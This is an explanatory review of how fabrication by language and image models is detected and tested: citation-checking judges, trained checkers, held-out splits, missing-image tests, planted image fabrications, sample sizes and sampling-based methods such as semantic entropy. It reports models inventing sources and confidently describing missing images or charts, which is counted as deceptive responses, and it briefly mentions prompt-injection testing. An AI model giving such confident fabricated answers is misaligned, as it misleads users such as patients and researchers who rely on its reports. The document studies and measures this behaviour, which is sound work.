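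SAFE checks claims against only the snippets on the search results page. It can reject a true claim if the supporting sentence is in a table or footnote that no snippet shows, and it can accept a false one if a snippet is ambiguous. Fan and colleagues note that most researchers still use SAFE, and they built a successor that opens the sources. Their judge searches up to five times, stopping once it has enough evidence. After each search it can open about two web pages and one PDF. It then compares the claim with the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. If it cannot decide, it passes the claim to a model that can browse the web freely.

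To test the judge, two postgraduate students labeled just over 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took about ten hours because they had to read the papers. The judge agreed with them on 97.0% of claims about whether the reference was correct and on 87.9% about whether the source supported the claim. SAFE reached 94.0% and 81.8%. An OpenAI model with web search reached 98.0% and 84.9%, at about three times the cost of the new judge. The sample was small, so the judge's lead over the OpenAI model on support amounts to only about four claims. The students agreed with each other on support 92.5% of the time.

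### Whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim

Searching a library index can expose an invented title, such as those the chatbots gave for Adam Kalai's dissertation. If the paper is real, someone or something still has to read it to check whether it contains the finding the model cites it for.

HalluHard scores the two errors separately. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text. To limit costs, the team used 100 opening questions from each of the first three subjects, giving at most 1,500 claims per subject for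 each model.

Under the scoring instructions for legal cases, a reference fails if any detail is wrong, including the year or the page, and a claim fails if the source supports only part of it. A "reference error" can therefore be a real source with a wrong detail. The judge does not count a claim as a fabrication when it cannot open the source for technical reasons. It also checks only claims that carry a citation, so it misses false statements with no source attached.

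Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated in 30.2% of cases with web search, the lowest rate of any configuration, and in 60.0% without it.

| Model | Reference errors | Content errors | Content errors among claims with a correct reference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | about 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | about 24% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking mode | 28.1% | 73.8% | about 66% |
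| GPT-5.2, thinking mode, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | about 49% |

The last column is calculated from the published rates, which show that nearly every claim with a faulty reference also failed the content check. Search removed most of the faulty references for both models, but about half of the claims that GPT-5.2 cited correctly still lacked support. A reader who checked only that the papers exist would have accepted those claims.

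Fan and colleagues suggest that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. Claude cited more encyclopedia pages, which may be easier for the models to read, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. This difference probably explains part of why Claude's rate was lower.

The change with search also differed widely between subjects, which the 30% average doesn't show. With search, Opus 4.5's rate fell from 85.6% to 29.2% on medical guidelines but only from 44.8% to 33.0% on legal cases, and on programming it rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. The programming figure is the share of whole answers with at least one invented package, function or argument, so the average combines two different units.

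Fabrication rates rose over the three turns in every subject except programming, where questions tended to narrow as the conversation went on, giving models less opportunity to fabricate. On research questions, between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in models' first answers came up again later. By then, the model had shifted its own input distribution by adding mistakes to it.

All the models in the HalluHard paper date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Without reasoning or search, the rate fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2, released four months later. Developers' own figures for later models are hard to compare with these. OpenAI has an internal hallucination benchmark for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. But two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the model's system card, the technical report on its testing, does not always properly explain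 the evaluations. OpenAI notes in its announcement that the scores are the maximum at any effort setting, and the setting can make a large difference. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 fabricated in 46.4% of claims with no reasoning and in 25.7% at high effort.

### Checkers trained on labeled examples

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the language model is given documents along with the question and told to answer from them. A checker can then compare the answer with the same documents, without searching for sources itself. Developers can train a fairly small model to do this if they have enough answers in which people have marked the unsupported parts.

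*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known collection of this kind. It contains 17,790 responses from six language models, which answered everyday questions from retrieved passages, described restaurants and bars from structured data, and summarized news articles. Annotators marked each unsupported span of words. For example, they marked a claim that 3D ultrasound scans give the best pictures between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, because the source passage recommended scans in that period but said the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. Two annotators labeled each response, and they agreed far more often on whether it contained a fabrication than on which words to mark.

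The annotators also marked statements that may be true but do not appear in the documents, such as a restaurant's policy on credit cards, and gave them an extra tag. Anyone training a checker on the collection can decide whether to count them.

Fabrications appeared in 14% of GPT-4's answers and 66% of Mistral-7B's, and in 69% of the restaurant descriptions but about 30% of the other answers. A checker could therefore score higher by recognizing the model or the task, without detecting the fabrication itself.

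Huang and Lane tested how well such checkers work on other data. SHAM-Bench combines 6,461 examples from six human-labeled collections, including RAGTruth, and covers six tasks from summarization to translation. The measure is F1, which combines precision with recall, the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table compares three checkers. Niu and colleagues trained the first on RAGTruth. The second, PsiloQA, was trained on synthetic data in which 96% of the examples contained a fabrication. The third, GPT-5-mini, is a general-purpose model that received only written instructions and could reason before answering.

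| Test set | Share of words fabricated | RAGTruth checker | PsiloQA | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RAGTruth, questions | 4.1% | 0.865 | 0.072 | 0.603 |
| RAGTruth, summaries | 3.0% | 0.835 | 0.053 | 0.541 |
| FaithBench, summaries | 15.4% | 0.323 | 0.225 | 0.387 |
| Mu-SHROOM, questions | 32.6% | 0.435 | 0.556 | 0.642 |
| Zhou, summaries | 46.6% | 0.357 | 0.547 | 0.514 |

The RAGTruth checker did best on data similar to its training data and much worse elsewhere. Huang and Lane traced this to how much of each answer it flagged. Most summaries in its training data contain few or no fabricated words, and it still flagged little in the other two sets of summaries, where fabrication was more common. The PsiloQA checker, by contrast, flagged far too much where fabrications were rare. Both checkers roughly reproduced the fabrication rates of their training data.

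A company that monitors a chatbot with a checker of this kind could easily be misled, because the flagged share may barely move if the company switches to a generator that fabricates three times as often. A steady flagged share is therefore weak evidence of a steady fabrication rate. Huang and Lane recommend training data that match the fabrication rate expected in use, but after a shift the company is usually still trying to find out that rate.

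The drop in F1 probably overstates how much skill the RAGTruth checker lost. The scores are averages over examples, and an answer without fabrications appears to get a perfect score if the checker flags nothing in it. About 70% of the question answers and summaries in the RAGTruth collection have no fabrications, so a checker that never flagged anything would score around 0.7 on a test set with the same mix. That same checker would score about 0.09 on the Zhou summaries, 91% of which contain a fabrication. The rate of fabrications in the training data does not fully explain the drop, because LettuceDetect, another checker trained on RAGTruth, flagged more often and scored 0.559 on the Zhou summaries.

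GPT-5-mini had the most even results across the six tasks, though it scored well below the RAGTruth checker on that checker's own data. A prompted model can also overfit. When Huang and Lane used software to optimize its prompt on 45 examples, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 0.603 to 0.636 on questions with a supplied document but fell from 0.402 to 0.364 on questions without one.

An unfamiliar document format can also cause errors. AlignScore, which checks whole sentences, did reasonably well on ordinary prose, but on the restaurant descriptions, where the source is a structured data record, about three out of four of its flags were false alarms. Huang and Lane think it was probably never trained on such records.

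### Transfer to other generators and to code

Changing the generator or the subject can make a trained checker less accurate, even when it doesn't compare text against a source. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector called TokenHD to find errors in mathematical solutions by scoring every token. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the original training solutions, and four other language models marked the errors in them. The team then tested the detector on solutions from other generators and on computer code, before and after adding new training data. The new data consisted of code from GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, plus mathematical solutions from Gemini.

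The F1 values below cover only answers that contain errors, so correct answers cannot inflate them. The false-alarm columns give the share of tokens flagged in correct answers.

| Generator and task | F1, original training | False alarms | F1, extended training | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini, mathematics | 0.65 | 1.3% | 0.65 | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 0.49 | 1.1% | 0.74 | 4.9% |
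| Gemini, mathematics | 0.41 | 4.1% | 0.42 | 2.8% |
| Gemini, code | 0.22 | 5.3% | 0.68 | 9.0% |

The original detector transferred well to mathematical solutions from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B but not to Gemini's. Performance fell most when both the generator and the task changed. On code, the false-alarm rate for GPT-4o-mini hardly changed while F1 fell by 0.15, so monitoring only false alarms would have missed the decline.

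The extra data helped a great deal on code. But code was then no longer out-of-distribution, so the gain shows the value of collecting new examples and provides little evidence about transfer. False alarms also rose, so part of the gain may come from the detector flagging more readily. Detection hardly improved on Gemini's mathematics, even though the new data included Gemini's own solutions, so the difficulty there may have little to do with unfamiliar style. Gemini's mistakes may be harder to find, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

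Min and colleagues also tried a less resource-intensive approach, in which they trained separate detectors and merged their weights into one. This worked fairly well on code, with F1 up to 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini. But with one merging method, the detector flagged 73% of the tokens in Gemini's correct mathematical solutions. A merged detector therefore needs to be tested again on every generator it will be used on, including those the separate detectors handled well.

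### Missing, outdated and wrong sources

Checking claims against sources works only if the checker can find the right source, which can become harder when the subject shifts. A search that finds nothing may mean that the model invented the claim, or that nobody has put the evidence online. HalluHard counts a reference as fabricated if the judge cannot locate it. That is reasonable for well-indexed papers, but it could penalize a correct citation to a local archive.

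Fan and colleagues ran into this problem when they moved from prose to code. Programs often define their own functions, which a web search won't find. Checking each function separately would have counted these as fabrications, so the team had the judge read the whole answer.

Obscure subjects are especially difficult because models also fabricate more about them. In a separate test with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about real but little-known artworks and papers and about ones they had made up. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and to fabricate on the obscure ones. The team suspects that the training text contains a few traces of the obscure items, enough to prompt a guess. Programming languages show a similar pattern. GPT-5 without reasoning fabricated in 29% of its answers on Python and 62% of those on Elixir, a much less common language.

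A false claim can pass if its source is outdated. HalluHard's medical questions come from guidelines published before 2023. If an agency has since changed a recommendation, a model that repeats the old one and cites the old document passes both checks. Fan and colleagues treat outdated information as a separate failure from hallucination, so this result is consistent with their definition, but a patient could still get outdated advice. A retracted paper poses the same problem, since its text still supports the claim. To catch these cases, the checker would also have to look for a newer version or a retraction notice.

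Retrieval can also return the wrong passage. Suppose a doctor asks for a child's dose of a drug and the system retrieves the adult dose. An answer that copies the adult dose passes a check against the retrieved passage, while an answer that gives the correct child's dose from memory fails. Better training of the checker does not solve this, because the checker already judges the answer correctly against the passage it has. SHAM-Bench may contain a milder version of the problem. Three of its six collections came without source documents, so GPT-5 retrieved documents for them afterwards. If a retrieved page lacks the fact the annotators relied on, every checker that uses the page will look worse than it is.

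### When the judge makes the same mistake

The model that judges a claim may have learned the same falsehoods as the model that made it. HalluHard's main judge is GPT-5-mini, which also wrote the research and medical questions. When GPT-5-mini answered the research questions with minimal reasoning and no search, 92.6% of its claims failed. It can still be a useful judge, because comparing a claim with a passage is easier than recalling the facts. But if the passage is vague, the judge may fill the gap from memory and count a misconception it shares with the generator as supported. The judge's instructions forbid such inferences, but language models do not always follow instructions.

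The judge's 87.9% agreement with the students is hard to interpret for the same reason. It does not show whether the judge was too strict or too lenient where they disagreed, or whether it was more lenient with OpenAI's models than with others. The 12% disagreement is also large relative to the 29.5% rate of content errors that the judge found for Opus 4.5 with search. If most of the judge's mistakes went in one direction, the true rate could be considerably higher or lower.

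In SHAM-Bench, GPT-5-mini found at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 spans that human annotators had marked as fabricated. Huang and Lane asked GPT-5.4 why it missed the other 2,524, and GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of them to annotator error. If that is correct, the scores understate how well checkers perform. But both models come from OpenAI and may overlook the same fabrications, so GPT-5.4 may have classified some real misses as annotator errors. Huang and Lane describe the percentages as approximate because no expert verified them.

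TokenHD's test labels also came from language models. GPT-5 and o3 labeled the mathematics, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the code. Because the labelers differed, the drop in F1 between the two subjects may not be due to the detector alone. Human raters gave the labels 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and 4.55 for code. These scores are reassuring, but rating finished labels is easier than searching a solution for errors from scratch, and a rater can easily overlook a mistake that both models missed.

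## Building held-out test data that contain the shift

The RAGTruth checker and TokenHD both scored well on data similar to their training data and much worse on some other data. The usual test would have shown only the good scores, because developers normally set aside a random sample of their examples as held-out test data and train on the rest. The held-out examples then come from the same hospitals, question writers and years as the training examples, so the score only measures how the system does on similar data.

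One experiment shows how much a system can gain from such shared features. ReXVQA is a large set of questions about chest X-rays, with a public training part and a held-out test part. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the public questions with the X-rays removed. On the held-out questions, it beat every leading image-reading model in the comparison, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written, and the held-out questions had the same patterns.

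A random split can also put near-copies on both sides. Neighboring slices of a CT scan look almost alike, so a network may do well on a test slice because it trained on the one next to it. Splitting by patient prevents this. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, took a similar precaution with 4,746 questions about images. They linked questions that shared an image or had identical wording into 3,141 clusters and never divided a cluster between training and test data. But the test questions still came from the same ten subject areas as the training questions.

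In its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI warns that its prompt injection tests don't show how well the model handles new attacks, because they use part of the data collected for training. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or other text that the model processes. For one set of attack tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that had produced no training data.

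### What each split isolates

Developers can hold out a whole category instead of random examples. The choice of category determines which shift the test contains.

| Held out | What the test isolates | What can still blur the result |
|---|---|---|
| A subject area, such as law | Reliance on familiar topics and formats | The new area may simply be harder |
| A hospital or scanner | Reliance on one site's equipment and routines | The patients differ too |
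| Facts later than training | Answers the model cannot have memorized | New events may differ in kind from old ones |
| Rare subjects | The effect of having little training text | Evidence for checking is also scarce |
| Another generator's outputs | Reliance on one generator's habits | The rate and type of error change too |

A detector can score low on new questions because they are hard or because they are unfamiliar. To tell these apart, a developer can train two versions of the detector on the same number of examples, including legal examples for only one version, and test both on the same new legal questions. The gap between the two scores estimates how much unfamiliarity lowers the score. If both versions score low, the legal questions are probably hard.

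Holding out one hospital's data for testing changes the scanner, the patients and the scanning routine together. This suits a company that wants to sell its neural network to a new hospital, but a poor result doesn't show what to fix. Reprocessing the same raw scans, as Kc and colleagues did to produce smooth and sharp CT images, changes one thing at a time.

A model can't recall events from after its training cutoff, so without search it has to abstain or guess when asked about them. These questions soon go out of date, because the next model's training data may cover the same events. What users ask also changes. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.2 and had the new model write the last reply. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) cautions that these results apply to one point in time, because user traffic changes.

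Citation counts are a convenient measure of how rare a subject is, as in HalluHard. Questions about rarer and more common subjects should have the same form, or differences in wording will also affect the comparison. When testing a detector on another generator's outputs, it helps to report that generator's fabrication rate next to the detector's score, because precision and F1 depend on that rate.

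### Questions with no valid answer

In some tests, researchers avoid fact-checking by asking a model about something that does not exist. If a researcher invents a paper and asks for the paper's main finding, any finding the model gives is a fabrication. The researcher only has to make sure that no real paper has the same title. But a good result on invented papers may not carry over to obscure real ones, on which the models Fan and colleagues tested were more likely to fabricate.

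Removing the images from questions about them is another way to put a shift into test data. Asadi and colleagues did this in Phantom-0, a test that covers 20 categories, such as medicine and science. They counted an answer as a "mirage" if the model described the missing image without expressing doubt, so they judged confidence by the answer's wording. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the team added instructions common in benchmark testing, the rate for most models rose to 90–100%.

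The invented content can also be skewed toward disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from several kinds of missing medical image, 200 times for each kind. The model often answered "normal", but more often it named a disease, such as a heart attack or melanoma. A failed upload could therefore lead to a false alarm about a serious illness.

OpenAI runs a similar test by removing all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a deceptive response rate of 87% for o3 and 9% for GPT-5 in thinking mode. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with missing content, including missing images, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not answer. The test was therefore no longer much of a shift for GPT-5, and its 9% rate is weak evidence of how it would handle other kinds of missing input.

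The improvement did not last in later models.

| Deceptive responses | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Missing chart, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing chart, free answer format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Web browsing tool that returns only errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary user traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI partly attributes the rise to prompts with strict requirements, such as "Only output an integer", which leave the model no room to point out that the chart is missing. Strict formats can't explain the whole rise, because GPT-5.2 was also worse than GPT-5.1 when the answer format was unrestricted. GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-5.1 on ordinary traffic, although that comparison used a different method and included other kinds of deception besides fabrication. A random sample of traffic would still have missed the weakness with missing charts.

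Models have more trouble detecting a wrong image than a missing one. Ahmed and colleagues asked models each of 1,000 test questions four times: with the right image, an all-black image, another image from the same subject area, and an image from a different area. Before training, the models fabricated answers to 45% to 88% of the questions with invalid images. The team then trained them to decline such questions, which reduced the range to between 3% and 18%. Black images no longer caused fabrications, and most of the remaining ones involved wrong images from the same area, such as another patient's chest X-ray.

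A model could get a perfect score on invalid images by declining every question, so the test also needs valid ones. Four copies of one model, trained identically except for their random starting values, wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25% of the questions paired with the right image. Training also used the same three kinds of invalid image as the test. The method reduced fabrication in subject areas held out from training and on a separate benchmark, but those results do not show how the models handle a damaged or badly cropped image.

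Ahmed and colleagues also explain why ordinary training and testing can miss the problem. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher training loss than the best model that uses it, by exactly

*I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*) = *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

where *H* is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. If the question nearly gives the answer away, this difference is close to zero, and training has almost no reason to prefer the model that uses the image. On the team's own questions, at least one of five models it queried gave the right answer without the image 46% of the time.

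These tests are also useful for evaluating detectors, because every substantive answer can be reliably labeled as fabricated. However, they measure only the detection rate. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires faithful answers to similar questions. A detector could also learn to recognize black images and still miss fabrications about ordinary ones.

### Planting fabrications in images

A detector for restored scans needs a different kind of test, with small false structures at known places in an otherwise faithful image. The *HalluGen* team makes such images by planting the fabrications itself. It begins with a diffusion model that restores a simulated low-quality brain scan. After each denoising step, the usual procedure adjusts the image to agree better with the measurements. To plant an intrinsic fabrication, HalluGen reverses this adjustment inside one to three small patches:

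*x*ₜ₋₁ = *μ*(*x*ₜ) − *λ* ∇‖(1 − *m*) ⊙ (*y* − *A*(*x̂*))‖² + *γ* ∇‖*m* ⊙ (*y* − *A*(*x̂*))‖²

Here *xₜ* is the image at step *t*, *μ* is the model's denoised prediction, *y* is the measured scan, *A* is the forward model and *x̂* is the current estimate of the finished image. The mask *m* is 1 inside the patches and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The *λ* term reduces the mismatch with the scan outside the patches, and the *γ* term increases it inside them.

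For an extrinsic fabrication, the method keeps the whole image consistent with the measurements, while extra terms push the patches away from the true image. These terms compare both pixels and features from a pretrained image network, so the change affects recognizable structure. For both kinds of fabrication, the push weakens toward the end, which lets the diffusion model blend the false structure into its surroundings. A final check discards images whose patches did not change as intended.

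The team made 4,350 images from 1,450 brain slices, with three versions of each slice: one without planted fabrications, one with intrinsic fabrications and one with extrinsic fabrications. Two experts who tried to tell the images with planted fabrications from ordinary diffusion reconstructions were right 50.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The planting method works poorly in smooth regions, where the diffusion model tends to remove the false structure, so the dataset is a weak test for detecting a false spot in uniform tissue.

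The team trained a neural network on these images to detect fabrications using the restored image and the low-quality scan, without a reference. Its AUROC was 0.91 for intrinsic fabrications and 0.77 for extrinsic ones. On 300 real outputs from three restoration networks, none of them a diffusion model, its AUROC was 0.73.

The size of this fall depends on the mix of fabrications in the real outputs. An equal mix would have given 0.84 on planted data. If the real fabrications are mostly extrinsic, the result should be compared with 0.77, and a fall to 0.73 could be chance in a sample of 300. The planted images also have exact labels, whereas people labeled the real ones, and in the team's own trial two experts agreed poorly on where the hallucinations were. In a set with equal numbers of good and bad images, random errors in one label in six would lower the measured AUROC from 0.84 to 0.73.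 The detector may therefore have transferred better than it appears to have.

The scores on planted images may be too high. The paper describes training on all 4,350 images and testing on 702 held-out ones, but it is unclear whether the 702 are in addition to the 4,350. If they are not, the detector may have trained on its own test data.

A second experiment shows the risk of synthetic test data more clearly. The team built a score called SHAFE, which uses a pretrained network's features to compare a restored image with the reference and gives the most weight to the worst patches. The team tried three such networks.

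| Network used in SHAFE | AUROC, planted intrinsic | AUROC, planted extrinsic | AUROC, real outputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet50 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| MedSAM | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| DINOv3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

DINOv3 had the lowest average on the planted fabrications but was clearly the best of the three on the real outputs. All three used the same 300 labels, so label errors are unlikely to explain the reversal. A developer who had only the planted images would probably have chosen the wrong version.

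### How many cases a test needs

A realistic test can still be too small. Suppose a model produces no fabrications in *n* independent cases. If its true fabrication rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a test finds no fabrications, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the fabrication rate is about 1% with 300 cases and 9.5% with 30. A single fabrication in 300 cases raises the bound to about 1.6%. Even with no fabrications, 300 cases are too few to support a claim that the model fabricates in fewer than one case in a thousand. That claim would take about 3,000 cases with no fabrications.

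The cases must also be independent. Claims from one answer often share a source. If 300 claims come from 60 answers, five from each, and the five in each answer are always right or wrong together, the test has only 60 independent cases, and the bound rises to 4.9%. The thousands of image patches in the CT test by Kc and colleagues are not independent either, because they all came from one patient.

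Published confidence intervals can understate this uncertainty. For some of its capability tests, OpenAI computes them by repeatedly resampling a model's attempts at the same problems. It notes that this method captures the randomness between attempts but not all of the variation between problems. It also notes that the interval can be too narrow when the success rate is close to 0% or 100%. If all 300 results are clean, for example, resampling gives an interval from 0% to 0%.

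The bound applies only to the population from which the cases came. Suppose children make up 1% of a hospital's scans, and a network adds a false structure to 30% of their images but never to an adult's. The overall fabrication rate is 0.3%, so a random test of 300 scans has a 41% chance of finding no fabrications. The hospital would then report an upper bound of 1%, which is correct for its patients as a whole but far below the 30% rate in children.

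A larger random test does not necessarily help. A test of 10,000 scans would include about 100 from children and produce about 30 fabrications, but the overall rate would still be 0.3%, and the problem would appear only if someone analyzed the children's scans separately. To show that the rate for children is below 1%, the hospital would need about 300 children's scans with no fabrications. A random sample would need about 30,000 scans to include that many children, so it makes more sense to select children deliberately and weight the results when calculating the overall rate. This works only for groups that the hospital already knows to look for.

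### Errors in the labels

Much research on detectors for language models relies on automatic labels. A common rule labels an answer as a fabrication if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with the reference answer. If the reference is "Jane Austen", the correct answer "The novel was first published in 1813 and its author was Jane Austen" is labeled a fabrication because its extra words lower the score to 0.27. The wrong answer "Jane Smith" scores 0.5, so it is not labeled a fabrication.

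*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares this rule and GPT-4o-mini with human judgment on 200 answers. People agreed with only 40% of the rule's "wrong" labels, but with 74% of GPT-4o-mini's. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both would probably do better on a random sample.

The choice of labels greatly changed the detectors' measured performance. The table gives AUROC for two small open models on the Natural Questions set. Perplexity measures how improbable the model's words were under the probabilities it assigned, while Eigenscore and eRank use its internal activations.

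| Detector | Llama, word overlap | Llama, GPT-4o-mini labels | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Eigenscore | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| eRank | 0.825 | 0.632 | 0.925 | 0.678 |

eRank was the best detector for both models with word-overlap labels, but semantic entropy was best with labels from GPT-4o-mini. The paper's most quoted result is a 45.9% drop for perplexity, from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is relative to the lower score, and the drop relative to the original score is 31%. But semantic entropy's score rose from 0.769 to 0.832 for Llama on the TriviaQA set.

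Answer length explains much of the inflation in AUROC. Word overlap penalizes long answers even when they are correct, and Eigenscore and eRank scores correlate closely with length, so both the label and the detector can treat a long, correct answer as wrong. In one experiment, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers without adding any information raised the AUROC from 0.852 to as much as 0.964.

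However, the link between length and error is only partly an artifact, since wrong answers really were longer in these data. With labels from GPT-4o-mini and five example answers in the prompt, the average length of several sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy. This signal could easily disappear if users began to ask for detailed answers, so a test should include answer length as a baseline and vary the requested length.

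GPT-4o-mini's labels have a separate problem because the study counts refusals as hallucinations. A detector therefore gets credit for flagging "I don't know", even though a model should say that when it lacks the answer.

Human labels can be least reliable on the most informative test items. In an audit by Ahmed and colleagues, two annotators disagreed on 13 of 140 answers about black images but on 46 of 140 about wrong images from the same subject area. A measured difference of a few percentage points on the wrong images may therefore be due more to how annotators labeled the answers than to how the models behaved.

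### Test items in the training data

Contamination occurs when test items enter a model's training data. The model may then reproduce memorized answers and so fabricate less on the test than in real use. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised accuracy significantly. They attribute this to models having learned the structure of public datasets and some leaked test questions, but their experiment cannot separate these two causes. The chest X-ray model shows that a high score doesn't require leaked test questions, because its underlying language model, Qwen 2.5, came out a year before the X-ray questions did.

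A common safeguard is to have a model guess the answers without the images, then remove the questions it gets right. But without the images, GPT-5.1 scored lower when told to guess than when the prompt implied that an image was present. The check therefore leaves in some questions that the model can answer without the image.

Asadi and colleagues call for private benchmarks, but these are harder for outsiders to verify and can also leak. OpenAI lists information that users provide among its training data, so a researcher who submits a private test may be giving the questions to the developer, depending on the terms of the account. Writing new questions for each model avoids this but makes the results harder to compare across models.

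## Asking the model several times

A held-out test measures how often a model fabricates on average, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. Looking the answer up requires a good source, which may be hard to find. A user can also check it using only the model, by asking the same question several times and comparing the responses. They should agree if the model learned the fact in training and differ if it is guessing. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which is consistent with guessing.

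Answers can differ because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it uses the probabilities unchanged. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two sentence openings to illustrate when answers vary. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model may give "footballer" a high probability, because Messi appears often in the training text. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so repeated samples will name different ones.

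### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT applies this idea to long answers, one sentence at a time. The model writes its main answer at temperature 0 and then 20 samples at temperature 1. In one version, a language model answers whether each sample supports each sentence of the main answer. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the average over the samples is the sentence's score. If 5 samples support a sentence and 15 do not, it scores 0.75.

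Manakul and colleagues tried four other ways of comparing the texts. One uses a smaller classifier that detects contradictions. The others measure the similarity of sentences, test whether the samples give the same answers to multiple-choice questions, or count how often the same words appear. The choice of method affects which true statements cause false alarms. A sample may leave out a minor detail, which the yes-or-no version counts as a lack of support. The contradiction classifier weighs only support against contradiction, which should reduce this problem.

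For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, and annotators labeled their 1,908 sentences. About 73% contained an error. The metric was the area under the precision-recall curve, on which guessing scores 0.73, the share of sentences with errors. GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 0.83, and SelfCheckGPT scored considerably higher. This important early result showed that a detector could work without a source to check against or access to the model's probabilities. But a detector that flagged every sentence would have had a precision of 73%, so the test is weak evidence of how precise SelfCheckGPT would be on a model that makes far fewer errors.

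### Semantic entropy

Comparing the wording of answers can exaggerate disagreement, because a model can express one fact in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning instead. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, tested the method more widely.

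1. Sample several answers to the question. The *Nature* study used ten, at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A language model makes this judgment.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which is higher when the answers are spread over more meanings.

If *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*, the entropy is

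*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

The standard version uses the model's probability for each answer. The version shown here only counts answers, so it also works when those probabilities are unavailable, and it performed about as well.

Suppose a model gives Kalai's birthday as 3 July in six of ten answers, as 15 June in three and as 1 January in one. The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

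Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. Ten different dates would give the maximum entropy for ten answers, 2.30 nats. Ten identical dates give 0, whether the date is right or wrong.

Ten answers can also agree by luck. If a model gives one particular wrong answer 90% of the time, the chance that all ten samples repeat it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The entropy is then 0, although the model sometimes gives other answers.

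Grouping can also go wrong. A Llama model gave the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service as "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely fabrication. Whether the difference matters depends on what the user needs, and the grouping step has no information about that.

Long texts need extra steps because one sample of a biography may cover the person's family and another the person's career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model answered every question three more times, and they scored each claim by the average entropy across its questions. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this method worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to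 be true.

The main test covered five sets of questions and six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wording and 0.698 for a method that prompts the model with its own sampled answers and the question of whether the best one is true.

Farquhar and colleagues also argue that semantic entropy handles unfamiliar subjects better than detectors trained on labeled examples, because it has no labeled examples for a new subject to differ from. In their tests, a trained classifier got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. But semantic entropy works only if the model's answers vary when the model lacks the fact, and that may not hold for a new subject or a new version of the model.

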